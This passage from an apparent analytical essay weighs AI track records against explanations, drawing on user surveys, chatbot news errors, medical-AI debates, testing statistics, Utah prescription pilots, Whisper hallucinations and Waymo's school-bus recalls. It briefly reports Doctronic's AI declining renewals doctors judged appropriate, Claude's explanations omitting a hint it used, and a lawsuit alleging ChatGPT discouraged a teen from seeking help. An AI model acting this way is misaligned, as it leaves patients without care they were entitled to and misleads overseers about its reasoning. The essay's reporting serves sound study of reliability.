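Just under 27% of people mentioned AI's mistakes as a worry, which PYMNTS's *AI Hallucinations Worry Users More Than Threat of Job Loss, Anthropic Says* misreported as the share who were "most concerned" about them. People raised 2.3 worries each on average, and for many of those who mentioned unreliability, it wasn't the main one. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. It is also the main fear of the wider American public, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned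 about AI in daily life*, from August 2026.

Anthropic's interviews suggest that many users have kept using AI despite having trouble with its errors. About 37% said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Only 22% said AI helps them make better decisions. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits for their decisions. The interviews included only active Claude users, so they missed people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes.

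None of the 13 worries that Anthropic lists is about not knowing why a model fails, which supports the view that users care about how often it fails and not why. But some users described a problem that comes from not knowing. One American said that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong makes you treat everything as suspect, and called the result a permanent "fact-check tax". That user has to check every answer, as in the "check everything" column of the table, because nothing shows which ones are suspicious.

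Errors haven't stopped AI from spreading, either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and that most had generally positive reactions. In the same survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These users seem unlikely to check AI's answers much.

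Surveys like these can't settle whether errors are disappearing, because users' standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. The study used only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For 14 pairs of models that people often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and the increase remained after the team adjusted for the kinds of question people asked.

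The share of such votes across all the models on the site, including new and better ones, rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, because better models and higher standards roughly cancelled out. These votes cover dull and unhelpful answers as well as false ones, but complaints about errors could likewise stay constant while errors become rarer.

### False answers about the news

Ordinary users get false answers about the news and often can't recognise them. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. The chatbots altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

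NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests how chatbots respond to false claims in circulation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated false information rose from 18% to 35% across ten chatbots, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to developers giving the chatbots web access and making them decline fewer questions, two changes that also made them more useful.

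The doubling exaggerates how much worse the answers became, because chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from about 26% to 35%. Correct responses also rose, from roughly 51% to 65% of all responses. A user who believed every answer would have formed more true beliefs and more false ones, much as o3 gave more right and more wrong answers than o1.

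Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run more recent tests. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing fact checks on them. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

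OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through the companies' interfaces for software developers, which OpenAI said wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI's objection is reasonable. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the chatbot could probably find published fact checks. People usually ask about a shocking picture on the day it appears, when there may be no fact checks to find.

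In Full Fact's repeat tests, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after the fact check came out. Other errors persisted, and in one case Grok corrected a false claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor. The lack of a published fact check is therefore only a partial explanation, but one that users could act on. A chatbot with web search is probably less reliable on a claim that nobody has yet investigated, so it makes sense to be more suspicious of its answers about breaking news than about last month's news.

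A user who asks about a fake picture and ends up believing it usually suffers very little harm. If thousands of people share the picture, the harm grows and falls mostly on others, such as the people it misrepresents, so a user who considers only their own risk will overlook it.

### One conversation in a million

Errors that are negligible for each user can also add up across all users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user has one conversation a week and one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, that makes about 1,200 failures a week, or more than 60,000 a year. Someone who has one conversation a week for ten years has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of seeing such a failure, so they can reasonably ignore the risk, but it would be unreasonable for the company to ignore it.

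The harm depends heavily on who gets the bad reply. Stokel-Walker reports that, by Sam Altman's account, around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts in their chats. If one-in-a-million failures happened at random, this group as a whole would get about one every two weeks. If distressing conversations made the failure more likely, and the rate for this group were one in 10,000, the group would get 50 a week. The weekly total for all users would rise only from about 1,200 to 1,250, so a company that watched only the overall rate would hardly notice the change.

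With everyday chatbots, not knowing the cause of a failure matters most when the user is in distress. The student who received Gemini's abusive message was shaken, but his sister was with him. Until people outside Google know what triggered that message, they can't tell whether people in distress are more likely than others to get one. The optimist's arithmetic also depends on users being able to judge an answer and decide whether to check it, which someone in a crisis may not be able to do.

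People without specialist knowledge are at a similar disadvantage, though usually with less at stake. In the exam experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they already knew the solution, and 47% of the time if they said they couldn't solve the problem. The groups were small, but it makes sense that the people who most need a chatbot's help are the least able to catch its mistakes. Axios also describes an Oxford University study in which AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions, whereas a doctor would have known what to mention.

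Some of the worst reported harm looks like a repeated failure rather than a rare glitch. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months, took his own life in April 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, Adam's parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from letting his family see that he needed help. His father testified to American senators that 377 messages from Adam had set off OpenAI's own checks for self-harm, but that nobody at the company alerted the family or the authorities. If that account is right, OpenAI could have acted on hundreds of warnings without knowing why the model replied as it did.

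## When is a good track record enough without an explanation?

When little is at stake, a user can reasonably care how often a chatbot fails and leave the causes to its developer. Some philosophers and medical researchers take the same view of serious decisions such as cancer diagnosis, provided somebody has tested the system thoroughly. Others think that a system whose workings nobody can understand should not be used for such decisions if there is any alternative. Much of this dispute dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "cancer" and "no cancer". Most of the arguments also apply to language models, with some changes.

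### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug helped.

Doctors have also trusted explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because participants taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

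By the same reasoning, insisting on an explanation could lead to more deaths. Suppose 10,000 people have a tumour, and an opaque program misses 5% of the tumours while a simpler, readable one misses 8%. Choosing the readable program would mean missing 300 more. People who argue this way would still approve a system only for a stated task, as regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, then compare it with ordinary care in trials and keep auditing it.

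A well-known case from pneumonia care challenges the view that a good track record is enough. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than simpler models did, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

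The network was right that asthmatics were at lower risk, given the care they received. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care, and a good record could have misled a hospital into doing so. The network would have done well in any test on past patients, but that record would no longer have applied if a hospital had used the network to send asthmatics home. Without the care that had lowered their risk, more of them would have died.

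### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the most developed defence of opaque medical AI. They call a system opaque if no person or group can follow the computation from input to output. They argue that adding a second program to explain the first doesn't solve this, because someone must then show that the second describes the first correctly.

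Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, doctors are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff may believe the dose it gives without being able to follow the calculation.

A record of past successes is only part of what makes a process reliable. Developers should also compare the program's output with known solutions and experimental data, check that results don't depend on quirks of the model, and draw on expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma took these criteria from work on computer simulations and accept that medical AI needs some different ones. The difference between simulations and medical AI matters because people write the rules of a simulation, whereas a neural network derives its own from data. Their paper is not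 quite consistent about transparency. The abstract says reliabilism doesn't require it, but a later passage calls it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with the gap between justified belief and justified action.

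That gap is harder to bridge when the doctor can't see how the program reached its estimate. If she knows something unusual about the baby, she has to decide whether to raise or lower the estimate, and she can't do that sensibly without knowing whether the estimate already reflects it.

### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers don't meet this standard either. People are often wrong about why they made a decision. A loan officer who gives reasons for refusing an applicant may have been put off by the applicant's unshaven face and thought of the reasons afterwards.

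Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, but they think it should give the kind of reasons people give each other, such as "your income is too low for this loan", rather than describe the system's internal workings. They argue that demanding such descriptions from machines but not from people could keep better systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that people and machines are opaque in different ways. The workings of human minds are hidden, but they are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and their developers train them on different data for different goals. A machine could therefore be as good as a person at giving reasons and still be much more likely to do something unexpected. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision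 making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

Hill's reply fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that chatbot users expect a model to fail where a person would, and are often wrong. But Hill overstates how alike people are, since two judges may differ far more than two copies of the same model. Hill also accepts that if there were just one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly and behaved as predictably as people do, there might be no relevant difference between it and a person. This concedes a good deal, because long experience of a stable kind of decision-maker is itself a track record.

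### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that we often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. When data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of previous arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from being able to read the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions.

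Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

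A judge can check those rules against a case file in a minute. COMPAS is much harder to check. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, and a mistake can affect whether someone gets bail. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. (It is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it.)

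Two equally accurate models may both be too inaccurate for a court to use. The three rules also count against young men simply for being young men, but anyone can see this and argue about it.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Neither proposal conflicts much with the argument from medicine for using opaque systems when they are more accurate than the alternatives. The Lords committee's position does conflict with that argument, because the committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and law, even with some loss of accuracy.

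A slightly less accurate program may help patients more if doctors understand when to overrule it, because patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction.

### Reasons for the person affected

A track record also does little to help someone who thinks a decision about them is wrong, and the better the record, the harder it is for them to be believed. Suppose a bank's system refuses 10,000 loan applications and 1% of the refusals are mistakes. If the bank cites only the system's record, all 100 people who were wrongly refused get the same answer, that 99% of refusals are correct.

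People who want to appeal a decision need to know what it was based on, as Zerilli and colleagues themselves point out. An applicant who learns that the system counted a debt she has repaid can prove the repayment with a bank statement. She doesn't need to know how the network combined the debt with everything else. An explanation can therefore be enough for an appeal even if it is of no use to an engineer.

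Patients may have different needs. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Durán and Jongsma think a patient can make a meaningful choice without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as the doctor can discuss the possible treatments and their risks and side effects. When a system offers only one treatment, they see the problem as the lack of choice, not the algorithm's opacity.

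### What explanations added afterwards can do

As a compromise, developers often keep the opaque model and add an explanation after each decision. For medical images, this is usually a heat map showing which parts of the picture influenced the result. Rudin shows that such maps can be uninformative by reproducing a picture of a dog with two heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

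She adds that an explanation that always matched the model would be a readable replacement for it. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which those are. In a test reported by The Decoder, every heat-map method was worse than radiologists at finding signs of disease, and the researchers concluded that the maps couldn't yet validate individual clinical decisions.

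In a 2021 article, "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care", Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend thorough testing, including on data from elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition of use. Explanations added afterwards can tell researchers something about how a model works overall, but they rarely show whether a particular decision is right. Several studies even found that explanations made clinicians less likely to notice a bad decision. The article is part of Oakden-Rayner's 2021 thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

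The explanations available for opaque systems may make errors harder to catch, which weakens the case for requiring explanations as a safeguard. Their unreliability also weakens the case for opaque systems. If a patient or a judge asks why a system made a particular decision, its defenders can cite only its average performance. Rudin uses the same weakness in explanations to argue for models that need no separate explanation.

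The thesis also gives a cautionary example from the 1990s and 2000s, when American clinics widely adopted computer programs for spotting breast cancer after promising studies. The programs didn't bring the expected benefit to patients and may have harmed some. A good track record in the laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than one in the clinic.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes such explanations as unstable and only partly faithful to the model. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* nevertheless calls explainability an ethical imperative and relies on clinicians to guard against misleading explanations, which is a weak safeguard if the clinicians are the ones misled.

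### How many clean trials does it take?

If testing has to carry most of the weight, it matters how much testing can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. Its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the bound is 1%. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of such a run. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

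| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for a clean run at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

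Systems that meet the target will often fail this test. Suppose the tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is half that, 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 trials is only 22%. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it is still only 74%.

The third row is the 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues wanted from the most critical agents. To demonstrate that accuracy, an agent would have to handle 1,000 requests a day for 300 days without an error, and somebody would have to check all 300,000 results.

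The last row is a standard target in aviation, that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft in the air day and night would need about 340 years to fly three billion hours, so engineers have to calculate the rate instead of measuring it in flight. If an aircraft is lost only when two units fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is once in ten billion hours. But this calculation works only if the engineers understand the design well enough to know how the units fail and that nothing can disable both at once.

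*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, the same figure that the 3/n rule gives. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

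More precise claims take far longer to support. To measure a fatality rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years, so test driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

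A larger fleet could reach the lower figure of 275 million miles in about a year, with 5,000 cars each driving 150 miles a day. But those cars would already be on public roads, so people would bear the risk while the evidence built up. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a bad crash may turn the public against them and stop the industry.

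### What a track record assumes

All these figures are based on the assumptions that the system stays the same, that it will meet the same kinds of cases as in the test, and that one failure doesn't make others more likely. AI systems often break all three.

Aspirin's old record still counts because it is the same molecule that doctors prescribed a century ago, but a chatbot's developer may replace the model after a few months. If a hospital gets a new version every 60 days, it has to check 500 cases a day to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and it will finish only on the day that version is replaced. Even when the model stayed the same, a routine change to how Anthropic's servers shared traffic made one fault in Claude much more common. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by keeping one version, but it then misses improvements too.

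A system's track record could still count for something after an update if engineers knew what the update could affect. A new font on the results page shouldn't change how a program reads X-rays. But nobody can be confident that retraining a neural network will change only what was intended. OpenAI found this when a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality led the model to mention goblins outside that personality too. So the less people understand a system, the less they can rely on its old record after it changes.

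A system with a good track record can become less reliable when conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Rudin describes a neural network that relied partly on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the machine used rather than what was wrong with the patient. Such a network may do well until a hospital buys new equipment. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment program that was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

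A good overall track record can hide failures on unusual patients. Suppose a program always fails on a condition that affects 1 patient in 100,000. A test on 30,000 patients has a 74% chance of including nobody who has it. The conclusion that the program fails less than once in 10,000 cases would be true, even though it fails every patient with that condition. At a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the condition, the failure rate would be 1,000 times as high. To show that the program fails no more than once in 10,000 cases within a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 patients, a tester would need about 30 million patients in total.

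An attacker can produce unusual cases on purpose. KataGo's long record of beating people at Go did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit a weakness in its play.

The assumption of independence can fail during testing. If a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each and the model behaves the same way every time it repeats a scenario, those 30,000 trials count as only 300 independent ones. The bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

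A good track record in use can also mislead when many copies of a program share a fault. Suppose 10,000 copies each handle one case a day, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, such as an unfamiliar date format, makes them all fail. After 300 days without a failure, they have handled three million cases, so the 3/n rule seems to put the failure rate below one in a million. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. Because the copies all fail together, the record contains only 300 independent trials, one for each day.

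Ten thousand doctors who each make a mistake once in 10,000 cases would cause the same number of errors in the long run, about one a day. Colleagues can deal with one error a day but may not be able to deal with 10,000 in one morning, especially if the hospital has cut staff because the program was so reliable. However, a single repair can correct a shared fault in every copy, while nobody can retrain 10,000 doctors overnight.

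### Where the two sides part, and what language models change

Both sides want thorough testing, and nobody has much reason to prefer an opaque model to an equally accurate one that people can understand. They disagree about cases where the opaque system does better on average. Whether its track record is enough in those cases depends largely on how far people have to extrapolate from it.

A track record on screening scans applies to new scans with little extrapolation, because a hospital sees thousands of similar cases. It also usually learns later who had cancer, so it can count the program's failures and compare them with its radiologists'. If the program stays the same and clearly misses fewer cancers, the argument from medicine is convincing. The argument is much weaker for a system that must almost never fail or that constantly faces new situations, because no feasible test can cover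 enough cases. Understanding how such a system works would show which untested cases are safe.

Better accuracy won't resolve the disagreement about appeals, because someone who thinks a court owes a defendant reasons will think so even if the court's software is nearly always right.

Rudin's solution is harder to apply to language models because her ban covers only tasks that a readable model can do equally well, and no short list of rules can summarise a medical history or answer a patient's questions. But an organisation may also use a language model for a job that doesn't need one. If three rules predict rearrest as well as a commercial program with 130 inputs, a court would need a strong reason to use a chatbot instead of those rules.

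Language models also complicate the argument of Zerilli and colleagues, because they can easily give the ordinary reasons it asks for. A model can refuse a loan and write an explanation as sensible as a loan officer's. Anthropic found in experiments that such explanations can leave out what influenced the answer, as when Claude worked backwards from a hint without mentioning it. People also leave out what influenced them, so the model's explanation might still meet the standard Zerilli and colleagues set.

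When a bank uses a model to refuse an applicant, the written reason she receives is sometimes enough for an appeal, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. If it says her income is too low and she can show that it isn't, the bank should reconsider. But if the model actually reacted to her name, a respectable reason would hide the discrimination. A single refusal can't reveal this, so the bank would have to run many applications through the model twice, changing only the name. This tests the model's behaviour and doesn't require an explanation.

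A chatbot that answers anything doesn't have one track record, since its results on tax questions are weak evidence of how it will do on drug doses. An organisation can get closer to a single track record by treating a language model more like a drug. It would fix the version and the instructions, allow only one task, test the model on the organisation's own cases, and restart the record whenever something changes. The model would then be about as easy to assess as an older classifier, but the organisation would lose much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

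## What do high-stakes deployments do about failures they cannot explain?

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. Utah has treated the system rather like a new drug, approving it for one condition under medical supervision. The company and the state tried to make sure that any failure would be small and found early, but nobody had to explain in advance how the AI might fail.

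### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI handles only mild to moderate acne in adults and can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Anyone who needs a different kind of drug, or who isn't improving, goes to a human clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

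| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

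To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 200, the chance of seeing no serious harm would still be 61% in the first 100 patients and 8% in the first 500. Nolla says it also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resemble the app's users. But the pilot's safety comes mostly from the short drug list, since a badly chosen acne cream will rarely do lasting damage and the patient can stop using it.

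The agreement target is better at stopping a poor system. If it applies to 100 prescriptions, an AI that doctors agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements. If they agree with it 93% of the time, the chance is 29%.

Measured agreement also depends on which doctor's opinion counts. Another company, Doctronic, already had a pilot in Utah using AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The system would therefore fail a 95% test that counted only the first doctor's opinion, but pass one that needed only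 one doctor to approve.

The doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the five months of results would then be from a version no longer in use.

Doctronic's doctors were still approving every prescription after seven months, so a staged rollout doesn't have to relax oversight on a fixed timetable. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the state judged that existing safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

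The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement for the earlier pilot only afterwards, and it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state didn't suspend the pilot, but it set up a joint working group with the board and involved board members in planning the acne pilot.

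The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. A patient seeking compensation for a bad reaction would presumably have to show that the prescription caused it, but not why the AI chose that prescription.

### Sentences that no patient said

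Medical transcription, an earlier use of AI, spread much faster and with weaker checks. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The team judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence or false personal details. They were somewhat more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in recordings with longer silences.

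The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical note-taking tool based on Whisper. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. The tool's maker, Nabla, had adapted the model for medical language and expected clinicians to check the notes. But Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety.

A doctor who reads the note right after an appointment may notice an invented symptom. A week later, neither the doctor nor the patient can compare the note with what was said. The design included human review, but the company had deleted the evidence a reviewer would need.

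The 1% rate comes from 2023 runs on recordings that included many people with a speech disorder, so it doesn't measure how often Nabla's tool invented text, let alone how often current tools do. But the problem with deleting recordings doesn't depend on the rate.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo's engineers explained the failure within weeks.

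*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes the cause. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and should move. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

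The first known case of the fault was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

But the cars continued to pass school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for one, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency was also told of an incident on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo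 vehicle* reports one more in Austin on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

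The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the new investigation. If there were three times as many incidents afterwards as during those nine weeks, the weekly rate would still have roughly halved. The estimated improvement would be smaller after accounting for school holidays and larger after accounting for growth in the number of cars. But the fix clearly didn't end the behaviour, as robotics safety researcher Phil Koopman had already concluded early in 2026 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

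The January incident suggests how Waymo's repair could have worked and the illegal manoeuvre still recurred. Waymo may well have fixed the fault that made its cars move off to get out of a bus's way, but in January a car made the same manoeuvre after a remote worker answered a question wrongly. As with Anthropic's server faults, explaining one cause wouldn't have revealed the others.

### How much does the overall crash record count?

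Waymo's crash record is much better than its record around school buses. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. In an earlier study co-written with Waymo employees, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. That study is a useful check because Swiss Re supplied its own insurance data for comparison, but it isn't fully independent.

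Neither study covers most of 2026, but they are still fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do where the cars operate. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer.

A low failure rate per mile is weak evidence that Waymo's cars handle school buses well. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and the 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, so Waymo received roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But a car can fail in this way only when it meets a stopped school bus, and Waymo's filing doesn't say how often that happened. The failure rate would be 12% if it happened 100 times and about 0.1% if it happened 10,000 times.

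Human drivers also break this law. Six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January, only one of them Waymo's. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before it decided on a recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is a fair way to judge whether the cars make streets safer overall, but it is a less convincing defence of a particular fault that Waymo can correct in every car at once.

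People can also mistake an unrelated incident for a repeat of an earlier failure. In January, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA said the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The crash did not involve a stopped bus, and NHTSA is investigating it separately.

Late in 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. Days later the company announced two more recalls, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. In these cases, as with school buses, a temporary instruction overrides the ordinary rules of the road. That may be a coincidence, but testers could look for the next fault in similar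 situations.

### What can a refused borrower demand?

A camera may catch a car passing a school bus, but if a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never find out about the mistake. The law therefore gives people affected by some decisions a right to reasons, but usually not to an explanation of how the system works.

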